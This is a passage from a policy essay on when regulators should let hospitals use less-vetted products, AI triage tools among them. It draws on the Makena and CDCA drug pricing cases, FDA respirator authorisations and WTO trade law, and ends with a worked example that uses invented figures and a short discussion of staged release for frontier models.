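With the other numbers unchanged, the competent gate prevents as much harm as it causes when h is about 0.6, so the vetted systems don't have to be much safer. But if fewer than about a third of the hospitals have an alternative, the gate causes more harm than it prevents, and if only ten of the 100 do, the result is −49. Most of Europe's exempted cell and gene therapies seem to have no authorised alternative, so a necessity test there would have few products that it should block and many that it could block by mistake.

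For AI, most of these quantities are unknown. The cost of a review is the easiest to find out, and researchers could estimate how many hospitals have an alternative by searching the market for a sample of them. Researchers can't get s and f from approval rates, as was the case with FDA's figures for compassionate use, so independent specialists would have to re-examine a sample of decisions, including refusals. h depends on whether vetted systems are safer. Hospitals could measure this for a triage tool, but nobody can yet establish it for the most capable AI agents.

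### Makena and the price of protection

The formula counts only the 100 proposals, so it omits the test's effect on prices. A rule that keeps less-vetted products out also protects the seller of the vetted one from competition. If the seller raises its price, every buyer pays more, including hospitals that would have chosen the vetted product anyway.

For years, American pharmacies compounded hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a hormone injection meant to prevent preterm birth, and charged $10 to $20 a dose (Hutchison, 2011, *FDA Allows De Facto Generic of Pricey Preemie Drug Makena*). In February 2011, FDA approved a branded version, Makena, and its owner, KV Pharmaceuticals, priced it at $1,500 a dose. KV had seven years of exclusivity, although it had relied on publicly funded research to show that the drug worked. It wrote to pharmacists that FDA would no longer tolerate their versions. Thies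 (2011) pointed out in *Cost of Compliance* that this was consistent with FDA's long-standing policy on copies of approved drugs.

FDA (2011) replied on 30 March that KV was wrong and that, "in order to support access", it would not act against pharmacies that made the drug safely and properly for individual patients. Two days later KV cut the price to $690, according to Pink Sheet's *KV Cuts Makena Price 54%, Increases Medicaid Rebates, But Is It Enough?* (2011). That was still at least 34 times what pharmacies had charged. *Georgia Department of Community Health Requires Showing of Medical Necessity* (Thies, 2011) described how Georgia's Medicaid programme, which pays for the care of people on low incomes, reversed the test by requiring doctors to justify prescribing the approved drug instead of the compounded one.

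The FDA acknowledged that an approved product gives more assurance of safety, because a sterile injection can become contaminated. But it found no significant concerns when it investigated samples of the compounded drug, according to *FDA Maintains Compounding Exemption for KV Pharmaceuticals' Makena* (Gaffney, 2012). Researchers at Harvard later compared insurance claims for more than 3,800 women. According to Harvard Medical School's *Sticker Shock*, Makena cost an average of $10,917 per pregnancy and the compounded version $206. The preterm birth rates were 23.9% with Makena and 25.2% with the compounded version, not a statistically significant difference. Only 535 of the women took Makena, so the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, and two of the researchers had salary support through a collaboration with the insurer Aetna. Still, the study gives no sign that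 Makena was much better for patients, though it cost about $10,700 more.

The patients may not have benefited from either version of the drug. FDA had approved Makena based on a trial of 463 women, in which 37.1% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on placebo. It required a larger trial to confirm the benefit. The Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025) reports that in this second trial, of 1,708 women, the rates of preterm birth were 11.0% on the drug and 11.5% on placebo. FDA withdrew approval in April 2023. Medicaid alone had spent about $355 million on the brand between 2019 and 2021. A strictly enforced necessity test would have sent even more patients to the expensive version of a drug whose benefit was never confirmed.

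The company that owned Makena had to run the second trial as a condition of approval. Pharmacies had supplied the drug for years without any such duty, and if it had stayed a compounded product, doctors might still be prescribing it. FDA staff drew on that trial when they proposed to bar pharmacies, too, from compounding the drug for this purpose (Buhay, Taylor and colleagues, 2024, *FDA Briefing Document*).

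### A hospital makes its own capsules

About 60 people in the Netherlands have a rare inherited metabolic disorder for which they must take chenodeoxycholic acid (CDCA) for life. Doctors had prescribed the drug for this disorder since the 1970s, although it was authorised for gallstones. According to the Dutch competition authority, ACM, a pack of 100 capsules cost at most €46 in 2008, when the company now called Leadiant acquired a version of the drug. The price rose to €885, then to €3,103. In 2017 Leadiant obtained EU authorisation for the rare disorder, with ten years of exclusivity, and raised the price to €14,000, or about €153,000 per patient a year.

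Dutch insurers would not go on paying this price, so in April 2018 a university hospital in Amsterdam started making its own capsules, which it said it could do for €25,000 per patient a year, according to DutchNews' *Dutch hospital can make cheaper version of drug, health inspector say* (2018). In *Pharmacy Compounded Medicines for Patients With Rare Diseases* (2021), the hospital's pharmacists, Polak, Jacobs and Kemper, argued that the patients had an unmet need because a medicine that insurers won't reimburse is inaccessible. The Court of Justice rejected much the same argument in the Polish case, at least when price is the only reason.

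Most Dutch patients switched to the hospital's capsules within four months. ACM's *Summary of the decision on objection on abuse of dominance by Leadiant* (2023) concludes that Leadiant lost its dominant position during that period. Leadiant did not lower its price, but insurers no longer had to pay it.

Then the hospital had to stop production. Leadiant had asked the health inspectorate to intervene, and a government laboratory found unknown impurities above the European limit in the hospital's active ingredient. The hospital had also failed to check the ingredient against a general European standard, according to *Vragen van het lid Van Gerven (SP) aan de Minister* (Van Gerven and Bruins, 2018), an exchange between a Dutch member of parliament and the minister for medical care. Leadiant had a commercial motive, but its complaint led to the discovery of a real defect in a less-vetted product.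 The patients went back to the €14,000 packs until January 2020, when the hospital resumed production with an ingredient that met the standard.

Ten of the hospital's patients were children who needed smaller doses than Leadiant sold, so their need did not depend on price. While the hospital had no suitable ingredient of its own, its pharmacists diluted the contents of Leadiant's capsules for them. A necessity test applied to each group separately would have let the hospital treat these children regardless of price, but would probably have stopped it from treating the adults.

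In both cases the company's power came mainly from legal exclusivity, and a necessity test would have strengthened that power by removing the cheap substitute. CE marking gives AI software makers no comparable right, so a second firm can seek certification and compete. The danger is greatest in narrow uses, such as triage for children, where only one product may be certified for years.

### When staff use the tool anyway

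A refusal prevents no harm if people ignore it. If a quarter of the hospitals that the competent gate refuses used the less-vetted system anyway, the gate's net benefit would fall from 77 to about 53. This estimate assumes that unsanctioned use is no more dangerous than permitted use, which is optimistic because nobody is likely to monitor unsanctioned use or report what goes wrong.

AI note-taking in the National Health Service (NHS) shows how easily non-compliant tools can come into wide use. In April 2025 NHS England promoted the software and set minimum standards for it. Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals* reports that by June NHS England was writing to doctors that non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice". Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI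 projects* recounts that NHS England used the letter to tell NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet the standards. BusinessCloud reported that several of the tools were in use on free trials or without formal commissioning.

The letter shows that an outside supplier's software, like software a hospital writes itself, can spread without reaching a reviewer who could ask about alternatives. It does not show that a ban drove anyone to these tools, since some clinicians had probably started using them before the standards existed and carried on.

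Doctors also had good reasons to want the software. In an NHS England-sponsored study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites, clinicians spent 23.5% more of their appointment time interacting directly with patients, and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift, according to Pharmacy Business. If no compliant product had been available, those departments would have lost something like that gain under a ban. A measurement like this could replace the invented 5 in the formula, though NHS England was not a neutral sponsor.

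The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* reported that in January 2026 NHS England published a list of 19 suppliers that had registered as meeting its standards. Clinicians who want to save two or three minutes per patient can now choose from the list, and having that option is likely to reduce unsanctioned use more than another warning letter would. However, the suppliers certify themselves, so most of these tools are only weakly vetted.

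### What happens to the next product

Easy exceptions may also reduce the number of vetted products over time. Suppose many developers decide that assessment isn't worth the cost, and the number of hospitals with a vetted alternative falls from 70 to 35 out of 100. The competent gate then yields only 3.5 units, because it can prevent harm at fewer hospitals and might wrongly stop more of them. A lenient policy can therefore look better than it is when judged on a single year's proposals.

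*Replacement Compounding*, by the law firm Sidley, makes this argument for the drug industry, using the Dutch capsules as an example. The argument is plausible, but neither the Makena case nor the CDCA case shows how many companies gave up on approval because regulators tolerated substitutes. The two cases do suggest that the argument's strength depends on what the vetting produces. Makena's approval led to a large trial that settled an important question. For CDCA, *The safety and effectiveness of chenodeoxycholic acid treatment* (Verrips, Dotti and colleagues, 2019), which has a Leadiant co-author, reviewed the records of 35 patients who had already been taking the drug. The Dutch minister thought it was good in principle for a company to register an old drug for a new use, but said the price should be in proportion to the effort. On that view, a developer that only files paperwork about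 an existing AI system has a much weaker claim to protection than one that pays for a serious trial.

### Four other gates

The simplest alternative is to drop the question of need and apply only a benefit-risk test. This has the great merit of judging a treatment directly by whether patients will be better off. Makena would have passed a necessity test easily, because no other treatment had been shown to do what it was approved for. FDA's advisers nevertheless voted 14 to 1 to take it off the market. NPR (2023) reported that one of them, the obstetrician Anjali Kaimal, asked of patients with no other treatment, "is false hope really any hope at all?" FDA's commissioner called the lack of an effective treatment tragic but described a favourable balance of benefit and risk as the "touchstone" of approval, according to Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*. A benefit-risk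 test would also allow a new AI system that was better than the certified one, which would avoid the −91 in the table.

Regulators need a benefit-risk test in any case, so a necessity test should be judged by how much it adds. If the benefit-risk test has already removed the most dangerous systems, stopping one of the rest might prevent only half a unit of harm, and the competent gate would then cause a net loss of 7 units. This is a serious argument against having both tests, but it assumes that reviewers can judge benefit and risk reasonably well, and they know least about the least-vetted systems. A necessity test limits how often they have to make that judgment on poor evidence.

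Supervised trials can produce the missing evidence. The same Amsterdam pharmacy also makes cholic acid, for another group of rare disorders. An authorised version exists, but its maker had not applied for reimbursement in the Netherlands, and there was little evidence that the drug works. So the hospital gives its own version only within a clinical trial of about 20 patients, and adjusts each patient's dose for effectiveness and safety. According to Polak and colleagues, an independent laboratory tests every batch of these capsules, whereas the checks on finished CDCA capsules are more limited because the pharmacy makes them in small batches for individual patients. Each patient in such a trial adds to the evidence, which can eventually make the exception unnecessary. An emergency department could similarly have a new model rank patients in the background while nurses made the real decisions.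 But a trial of this size would miss rare errors, and a hospital that likes the system has little reason to finish the trial.

Under liability, the hospital would choose the system, and either it or the developer would pay for any harm that follows. In principle this is the most flexible of the four options, because nobody has to define equivalence or wait for a reviewer, and the people who know the department best make the decision. The threat of a claim also applies to staff who use a tool without permission. But claims would be hard to prove. A patient who waited too long would have to show that the ranking caused the delay, that the delay caused the injury, and perhaps that a reasonable hospital would have used something else. If only one injured patient in ten could do so, the hospital would bear about a tenth of the cost and would take too many risks. Penalties also tend to come late.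 ACM fined Leadiant in 2021 for prices it had charged from 2017 to 2019, and ACM reports that the Rotterdam court upheld the decision in February 2025, with a further appeal still possible. That was a competition case, not an injury claim, but a patient suing over an AI system could hardly count on a quicker answer.

Monitoring after release can reveal what no earlier test could, including rare errors and the ways staff come to rely on a system. It also avoids keeping a good product from patients while assessors argue. But it can be slow, as the drug Makena shows. Its confirmatory trial finished collecting its main data in October 2018, more than seven years after approval, and the results came out a year later. FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020, held the hearing in October 2022 and decided in April 2023. Witten (2023) recounts in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public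 Hearing and Providing Recommendations* that the company argued the confirmatory trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States. FDA's drug centre answered that it had found no benefit in any of the subgroups it had planned to examine. Doctors could go on prescribing the drug throughout the dispute.

Software ought to be faster to monitor and withdraw. A busy department produces thousands of rankings a month, and a hospital can switch a model off the same day. The hospital would have to decide beforehand how many serious errors were too many, and pay clinicians to keep checking enough records to count the errors.

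## How could the test be written so that it holds?

Several of the failures so far came from the wording of the rule. Australian doctors only had to consider the registered alternatives, and the EU's rule for hospital-made devices sets no deadline for switching to a certified one. A drafter can close such gaps, but each fix takes staff time, causes delay, or keeps the product from somebody who needed it.

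### Who decides, and for how many hospitals at once

The easiest option is to let the user decide whether the test is met, as EU hospitals do for their own software and doctors do under Right to Try. It is also the weakest, because the user has usually already chosen the product. A regulator could instead judge every request, as the FDA does for experimental drugs. But if hundreds of hospitals applied, the regulator would end up relying on their own accounts of the alternatives.

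A national body could follow France and decide once for each combination of model version, task and patient group. A hospital would then only have to show that its patients fall within the decision. But a mistake would affect every hospital at once, so the body would need better evidence than for a single request.

American emergency use authorisation allows for urgency without leaving the decision to the user, even though urgency is the usual argument for doing so. The Secretary of Health and Human Services first declares that circumstances justify emergency use, and FDA then judges each product. According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), the agency can review a maker's data before any emergency and can authorise a product in advance when the threat is serious enough. A hospital that expects a bad winter could likewise apply in the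 summer to use a less-vetted model. The division of roles is also useful, because different officials would decide whether the queues are dangerous and whether a particular model is needed to shorten them.

### Who has to name the alternative

A department can't search for every alternative, and a regulator can't easily tell a careful search from a lazy one. Trade law handles a similar problem by dividing the work of proof between the two sides. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may restrict imports when this is necessary to protect human life or health, and the exporting country often replies that a milder measure would have been enough. According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, the main trade agreement in principle puts the burden of proof on the country that introduced the restriction. But that country doesn't have to start by proving that no alternative exists, because the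 complaining country must first name one. The defending country must then show that the alternative would give too little protection or is not "reasonably available".

The WTO Appellate Body, the organisation's highest tribunal, used this method in 2007, after the European Communities challenged Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres (worn tyres with a new tread). Retreaded tyres wear out sooner than new ones and so create more waste, and heaps of waste tyres catch fire and harbour mosquitoes that spread disease. The Europeans said Brazil could instead bury, stockpile, burn or recycle its waste tyres, and enforce its existing rules better. A lower panel rejected every proposal, and the Appellate Body agreed. Burying and burning tyres carried health risks, recycling cost too much to handle enough of them, and Brazil already ran collection schemes alongside the ban.

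Brazil's case was much stronger because it had defined its aim as reducing the risks from waste tyres "to the maximum extent possible". Few ways of disposing of tyres reduce those risks as much as not having the tyres at all. A hospital department could similarly declare that it wants the fewest possible errors, and any certified product with a slightly higher error rate than the less-vetted system would then fail. The rule should therefore require the department to set an acceptable error rate before it sees any results, and to have an outside clinical body approve that rate.

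Brazil still lost part of the case. According to InforMEA, an environmental law portal, the tribunal found the ban discriminatory in practice because Brazil had exempted tyres imported from its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc and its courts had allowed imports of used tyres. A necessity test could include a similar consistency check. A hospital group should not be able to call a certified product inadequate at one site while using it on similar patients at another.

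Although Brazil succeeded on the alternatives, defending states have lost about 91% of all WTO cases that reached a final ruling, according to Public Citizen, an American campaign group critical of the WTO. By its count, they lose even more often when they rely on an exception.

The WTO's agreement on technical regulations puts more of the burden on the complaining state, which must show that a regulation restricts trade more than necessary. Even under that agreement, the Appellate Body has thought it "incongruous" to demand a detailed plan for the alternative or a precise estimate of its cost, as Australia (2021) pointed out in a dispute over palm oil. For hospital AI, the tyres case offers a better model for dividing the burden. The hospital wants the exception and holds the patient records, so once somebody has named a plausible alternative product, the hospital is best placed to show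 why that product is inadequate.

### Certified vendors as complainants

Certified vendors could propose alternatives to a less-vetted system, as the complaining state does in a trade dispute. They know their own products and lose sales when a hospital uses something else. Interested parties do come forward. In the palm oil dispute, Malaysia proposed six alternatives to the EU's rules, according to the WTO's *European Union and Certain Member States* (2024). ISHN's *ISEA applauds FDA's move to end use of non-NIOSH-approved disposable respirators* reports that two American manufacturers' associations asked FDA to withdraw permission for unapproved masks before the agency did so.

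Inviting objections would make even a poor search informative. After the ten-minute web search described earlier, there was still a 41% chance that the product the hospital was looking for existed. Suppose the regulator also publishes the application, and a vendor with a suitable product has an 80% chance of responding. If nobody responds, the probability that the product exists falls to about 12%, as long as the search's chance of finding it and the vendor's chance of responding are independent.

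Vendors' self-interest would also distort the process. A vendor whose product covers only adults may claim that it "supports all ages", so an objection should count only if it cites the product's certified purpose. The vendor should also have to let the hospital test the product on past records free of charge. A vendor might also object to everything in order to delay its rivals. A 30-day deadline for objections would limit the delay, though it would disadvantage a small firm that doesn't read the notices.

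A less obvious problem is that vendors may not object. No vendor will object over a group of patients too small to be worth selling to, and a large developer that sells both a certified product and the uncertified one has no reason to. Patient groups, clinicians and the regulator should therefore also be able to name alternatives. Vendors should do no more than name them, and someone with nothing to sell must decide whether those alternatives are adequate.

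### When a product is too expensive to count

A drafter could ignore price, which favours sellers, or treat a product as unavailable when price negotiations fail, which favours buyers. The Court of Justice largely took the first approach in the Polish case, and many national rules on Europe's hospital exemption take the second. The WTO Appellate Body takes a middle position, under which a higher price alone does not rule out an alternative, but an alternative is not reasonably available if it is "merely theoretical" or would impose an undue burden, such as prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties.

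"Prohibitive" still needs a numerical definition, or each finance director will use a different one. The health service could publish a price ceiling in advance, such as an annual licence fee per thousand patients, and treat any more expensive product as unavailable. A vendor that objected would have to make a binding offer stating its price and when the product could be running. This would prevent a repeat of the Makena case. But vendors would probably raise their prices towards the ceiling, so the health service would have to revise it. A ceiling set too low would let almost every uncertified system through.

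### How large a deployment may grow

Caps on patient numbers, such as the Dutch limit of ten, suit cell therapies better than software. For emergency products, the FDA can restrict who distributes them, who administers them and who receives them. A regulator could similarly confine a model to named departments, and should count use across all of them.

The size of the cap could follow from the evidence. If E is the number of serious errors the regulator is prepared to risk, and p is the highest error rate that testing has not ruled out, then

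cap = E / p

After 3,000 test cases without a serious error, p is about 1 in 1,000. A regulator willing to risk ten serious errors would then let the model rank 10,000 patients. To reach 100,000 patients, a developer would need 30,000 test cases without a serious error. The cap would grow with testing, not demand, and a large hospital would reach it sooner than a small one.

### How the respirator exception ended

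A fixed end date forces a review, but it can end patients' access while they still have no alternative. A permission that ends when an alternative appears follows the need more closely, but somebody has to notice that one has appeared. Emergency use authorisation works mainly in the second way.

Besides the benefit-risk and necessity tests, FDA must find that the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease. It must also have reason to believe that the product "may be effective", a lower standard than approval requires. FDA reviews the authorisation periodically, including the maker's progress towards approval, and may revoke it if any condition is no longer met. If the Secretary ends the emergency declaration, every authorisation that depends on it ends too. A patient who has already begun treatment may continue if the attending physician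 finds it necessary.

FDA closed the exception for respirators in stages. It had opened the exception to imported masks in March and April 2020. It stopped considering new Chinese-made models in October 2020 and new models from elsewhere in March 2021, but hospitals could keep using models already on its lists. On 27 May 2021 it advised hospitals to move away from unapproved masks, and on 30 June it announced that permission would end on 6 July.

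The approved supply had grown a great deal by then. According to FDA, NIOSH approved more than 875 respirator models or configurations between January 2020 and June 2021, some of them from about 20 new domestic manufacturers. Surgical respirators were still on FDA's shortage list when the exception ended, but hospitals could use approved industrial models instead. FDA was therefore judging availability by whether hospitals could protect their staff. That is sensible, and requiring every category of mask to be back in stock would have kept the exception open longer.

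The exit worked partly because FDA had good information about supply from manufacturers, distributors, purchasing groups, hospitals, government stockpiles and its own imports database. The workplace safety regulator had also just told healthcare employers to provide approved or authorised respirators, so a hospital that kept using the old ones would have had to answer to two agencies. Masks are also easy to replace, because staff only have to open a different box and the hospital can send its leftover stock to a building site or another country. Many hospitals had stopped using the unapproved masks before the revocation, so FDA faced little resistance.

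Hospitals and regulators would have to prepare most of this in advance for AI. The regulator would need a register of which departments use which versions, and assessors who work fast enough for certified alternatives to appear. The hospital would need a contract it could end without penalty, records that another product can read, and nurses who can still rank patients without the model. Then 90 days might be enough to run two systems side by side and change over, whereas the European Commission has proposed ten years for hospital-made devices.

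AI permissions should also have a fixed end date. An emergency authorisation generally continues until officials end it, which is manageable when they have only a few lists of masks to track in a national crisis. With hundreds of hospital permissions, officials would miss some, so each one should lapse unless the hospital searches the market again and applies for renewal.

### What to publish

FDA publishes its emergency authorisations with an explanation, unlike its decisions on individual compassionate-use requests, but the explanation can lack any detail about alternatives. A notice in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal, only repeats the words of the law, that "there is no adequate, approved, and available alternative". Because this finding doesn't mention any product, a rival manufacturer can't dispute it.

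The respirator lists were more useful because FDA named each authorised model and, for each model it removed, gave the date and a link to the test results. For AI, the regulator could list the authorised versions the same way, along with the application, any objections and the reasons for the decision. Hospitals would have to remove patient data and details that might help an attacker, and some would dislike publishing their error rates.

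The people affected also need information. For emergency products, FDA must ensure, as far as practicable, that recipients know about the available alternatives and their right to refuse. A patient in a waiting room could learn from a short notice that a model is helping to rank the queue, and could ask a nurse to do it instead.

### The triage department applies

A clause that combined these choices might read:

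> A hospital may use a less-vetted AI system for a stated task and group of patients only if neither a vetted system nor the established method would keep serious errors in that group within a limit approved before testing. The hospital must publish a record of its search for alternatives. If anyone names a vetted system that the hospital could have running within six months, at or below the published price ceiling, the hospital must show why that system would be inadequate. Permission covers one version of the less-vetted system and a stated number of patients. It ends after 12 months, or 90 days after the regulator finds that an adequate vetted system is available, whichever comes first.

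The limit to one version is the most awkward part, because developers update their models often. The hospital could rerun a fixed set of past cases after each update and keep using the model if the results were still good.

Under this clause, our emergency department might submit the following page. All the figures are invented.

| Item | The department's entry |
|---|---|
| Need | Rank 40,000 adults and 10,000 children a year from nurses' notes, with serious errors in at most 1% of each group |
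| Search record | Eudamed and nine suppliers, 1–20 March, under "triage", "acuity scoring" and "patient flow". Eleven products found: nine do other work, one has had no independent assessment, one is certified for adults only |
| Comparator results, adults | 3,000 past cases: certified product 18 serious errors (0.6%), new model 12 (0.4%) |
| Comparator results, children | 3,000 past cases: nurses with a paper scale 60 serious errors (2.0%), new model 27 (0.9%) |
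| Cap | One department, 40,000 adults and 10,000 children |
| Monitoring | Clinicians check 250 random rankings a month in each group. Use stops at 13 serious errors in any quarter's 750 |
| Review date | 12 months after the start |
| Exit plan | Contract ends with the permission. Nurses rank without the model one shift a week. Both systems run together during any changeover |

**The request for adults is refused.** The maker of the certified product objects within the 30 days and offers to have it running in four months for less than the price ceiling. The department replies that the product needs two extra clicks per patient and made more errors than the new model. Neither point helps the department's case. The certified product's true error rate is probably between 0.4% and 0.95%, within the limit the department proposed.

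The refusal may do harm, because the new model would spare about 80 adults a year from a serious error if the gap of 18 errors to 12 is real. Chance could easily explain that gap if the two systems mostly failed on different patients. A drafter could add an exception for clearly better systems, but every applicant would try to use it. I would keep the refusal and let the department run the new model on adults in the background. The results could support an application for certification.

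**The model is allowed for children, with conditions.** The same vendor objects again and announces a children's version for next year, but a product that nobody can buy yet is not available. The paper scale counts as a comparator, because children gain nothing from software if the old method works well enough. However, the scale's error rate is probably at least 1.5%, so the model passes the necessity test.

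The regulator decides separately whether the model is good enough. Its true error rate could be as high as 1.3%, above the department's own limit. Even at that rate, it would make about 130 serious errors among the 10,000 children, compared with at least 150 for nurses using the paper scale. The regulator therefore allows the model for a year on three conditions. For the first month it runs only in the background, because Srirag and colleagues found that models do worse with live conversations than with finished records. When a nurse ranks a child as more urgent than the model does, the nurse's ranking stands. The department also counts errors among adolescents separately, because Narang and colleagues found a weakness there.

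Two clinicians, each spending five minutes per record, would need about 42 hours a month between them to monitor the children's records alone. If the model's true error rate were 1%, the department would reach 13 errors in a quarter, and stop using the model without good cause, about 4% of the time. If the rate had risen to 2%, the department would stop within the quarter about 73% of the time. More checking would catch a bad model sooner but take more of the clinicians' time away from patients.

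Suppose the vendor's children's version gets its certificate in the seventh month. The department runs it on the same 3,000 past cases, and if the regulator finds it adequate, the 90 days begin. The regulator should make that finding because the department may well prefer its own model by then.

### General release of a frontier model

The application form doesn't work for the general release of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems). The developer can't state a specific need on the first line, because millions of people will use the model for different things. Nearly every existing model would meet the need if the developer described it as "answering questions", but none would if the developer described it as "a more capable assistant". There is also no certified frontier model to compare it with. The exit plan would be just as hard to write, because other companies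 would soon build products on the model, and if the developer had published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody could recall the copies.

A benefit-risk test of the whole model, combined with release in stages, would suit this case better. The developer would have to show outside assessors what harm the model could help people do or might do by itself, and how well its safeguards withstood attempts to break them. It would then give a small group access before a larger one, and keep the weights private for as long as it might need to withdraw the model. The assessors would rely on the same unsettled methods that Cotra describes and would sometimes be wrong, but a staged release limits how many people a mistake affects before someone notices.

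A necessity test could still apply to particular uses of such a model. The hospital that builds a triage tool on it would submit the same page as before. The test would also suit special versions with some safeguards switched off. A team that protects a power company's software might need a model that will write working attacks, and the developer could first ask whether the ordinary version would be enough. That case has a named user, a definite task and an obvious comparator, and the developer can end access on a fixed date.
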